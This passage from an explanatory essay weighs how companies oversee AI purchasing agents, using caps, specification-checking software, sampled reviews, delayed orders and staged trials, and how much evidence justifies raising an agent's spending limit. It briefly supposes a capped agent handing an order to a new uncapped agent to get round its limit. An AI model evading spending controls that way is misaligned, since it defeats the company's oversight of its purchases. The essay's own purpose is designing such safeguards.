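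If a buyer could overrule the result, the current supplier would have a reason to lobby that buyer, and outsiders might stop bidding. The formula leaves out this drawback of final approval. Making the result binding requires careful work beforehand, because a poorly chosen weight or an unsuitable bidder affects the award directly. Seals would need to be fully qualified before the pump maker could safely promise the business to the winner.

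Firms can also set different approval rules for the same kind of software. Revilla and Saenz report that the chip company Advanced Micro Devices uses software from the firm Luminance to mark up confidentiality agreements autonomously. A utilities company uses Luminance's software to find contracts due for renewal and draft new ones, but the software doesn't send them. A bad renewal could commit the company for years, while an overcautious change to a confidentiality agreement usually just leads to another round of edits.

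### Alternatives to approving every case

Caps are the simplest alternative, and they made AI ordering cheaper and steadier in the Beer Game. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a general design for enforcing such limits. The company writes a specification that lists the agents, the tools and data they may use, and the points where work must pause for a person. Separate software checks the agents' actions against the specification and records them. If the pump maker's agent tried to order 5,000 seals, this software would hold the order until a buyer responded, however good the agent's reasons were.

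The specification also limits how agents may change the system. Without such a rule, an agent with a spending cap might pass an order to a new agent that has none. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype showing that selected parts of the design can work in running software, but it does not show how many bad purchases they would prevent.

A company can also check a sample of orders afterwards. If the pump maker places 5,000 small orders a year and each check costs $15, checking all of them costs $75,000, while checking one in ten costs $7,500. Sampling is mainly useful for measuring how often the agent is wrong. It misses most individual mistakes, so it suits purchases where mistakes cost little.

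Sampling can be slow to reveal a new fault. If an update made 2% of orders wrong, a buyer who checked ten orders a week would need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing a wrong one. The pump maker can find faults sooner by checking more orders just after an update, and by checking more of the orders that are large or go to recently approved suppliers.

With delayed execution, the agent queues an order, which goes out after a fixed time, such as 24 hours, unless someone cancels it. A buyer can then check only the orders that look odd. The delay is useless if everyone ignores the queue, so the company should have other software flag unusual orders. A day's delay is fine for seals needed next month but too long for a lorry that has to leave tonight.

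When a firm switches suppliers, gradually increasing Supplier B's deliveries has a similar effect, but only for defects that appear during the first weeks.

The most cautious alternative is a trial period in which the AI only recommends. This works well for reorders, because the pump maker soon learns how many seals it needed. It works less well for supplier switches, because if the AI recommends Supplier B and the buyer stays with Supplier A, nobody finds out whether Supplier B's seals would have failed.

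The pump maker could partly fill this gap by testing the agent on files from the company's past decisions, with the outcomes removed. These private cases make a fairer test than well-known ones such as KFC's, which may be in the language model's training data. The company's records still include few outcomes for suppliers it turned down.

### What should justify a higher limit

A company that wants to raise the limit on what an agent can order without approval needs evidence from decisions close to the new limit. Thousands of correct $50 orders are weak evidence about $5,000 orders, which may involve other suppliers, longer contracts and more determined fraudsters. During the trial, a buyer can review the agent's proposals above the current limit, so the company can judge their quality before it lets the agent act on them.

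For reorders, a trial of 300 proposals without an error could justify the $3,000 limit within months. For supplier switches, the pump maker probably can't collect enough evidence on its own. If reviewers catch 50% of the AI's errors and wrongly reject 10% of its correct proposals, reviewing the seal switch costs more than it saves once the AI's error rate falls below about 3.9%. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the pump maker would need about 75 similar switches in a row without a mistake. At five switches a year, that would take 15 years, and the firm would have replaced the model many times by then.

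Companies could decide which steps need human approval sooner if they pooled their results through a trade association or a software provider. However, a provider would have an interest in reporting successes, and another company's results may not apply if its parts are easier to replace than pump seals. Companies would also have to leave out confidential prices to avoid problems with competition law.

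Whoever keeps the record should define what counts as an error before the trial starts, because a bad order is easy to excuse afterwards. They should note what each error cost or would have cost, including errors that a reviewer or guardrail stopped. Otherwise the agent may look safe only because its errors were caught. The record should also identify the model and instructions behind each decision. After a major update, the old results are weaker evidence, so the company should repeat at least part of the trial.

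The same record should include the reviewers' decisions. If buyers rejected 40 proposals and later evidence shows that 30 of them were sound, the company has a reason to raise the limit or change how its buyers review. A very low rejection rate is harder to interpret, because it could come from a good agent or from buyers who approve everything. Planting errors in some proposals can help the company tell which explanation is right.

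It is sensible to raise limits in small steps and to lower them at once after a serious failure. The pump maker might raise its limit from $600 to $1,200, collect results for several months, and then decide whether to raise it to $3,000. Gartner also recommends contingency plans for failed autonomous decisions, including a way for people to intervene quickly and an analysis of each incident.

### Whether better models make approval unnecessary

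The case for dropping approval is that, by the formula, reviews will eventually cost more than they save if models make fewer mistakes while reviews cost the same and stop as many good decisions. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who catches half of the bad seal switches saves $2,575 on average and costs $10,415. Reviewers may also get worse as mistakes become rarer. Waiting for approval can also be expensive when a supplier suddenly stops delivering.

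BCG predicts that by 2030, AI will run many supply chain processes autonomously, while a small team of experts handles critical decisions. But Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025 and found that 83% of their organisations were introducing AI step by step, while only 17% were redesigning their processes immediately.

Better models won't necessarily make fewer mistakes per decision, because companies will probably give them harder decisions. Fraudsters also change their methods when the old ones stop working. And some mistakes come from missing information. If Supplier B changed its source of rubber last month and told nobody, even an excellent model will judge the seals by outdated test results. A human reviewer may not know about the change either, but an engineer who visits the factory might notice it. Future agents may be able to find more of this information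 themselves, for example by questioning the supplier's staff or reading data from its machines.

The argument for dropping case-by-case approval is already convincing for reorders and tail spend, provided caps and sampling replace it, but it is much weaker for supplier switches. Five reviews a year at $2,000 each would cost the pump maker $10,000, which is modest when a single bad switch can cost $515,000 and the AI's error rate is still unknown. The pump maker can also avoid most of the cost of wrong rejections by letting reviewers order another test. If it wants to try switching suppliers without approval, it should start with parts that have two qualified suppliers and carry no safety risk, because it can move those orders back within a week.
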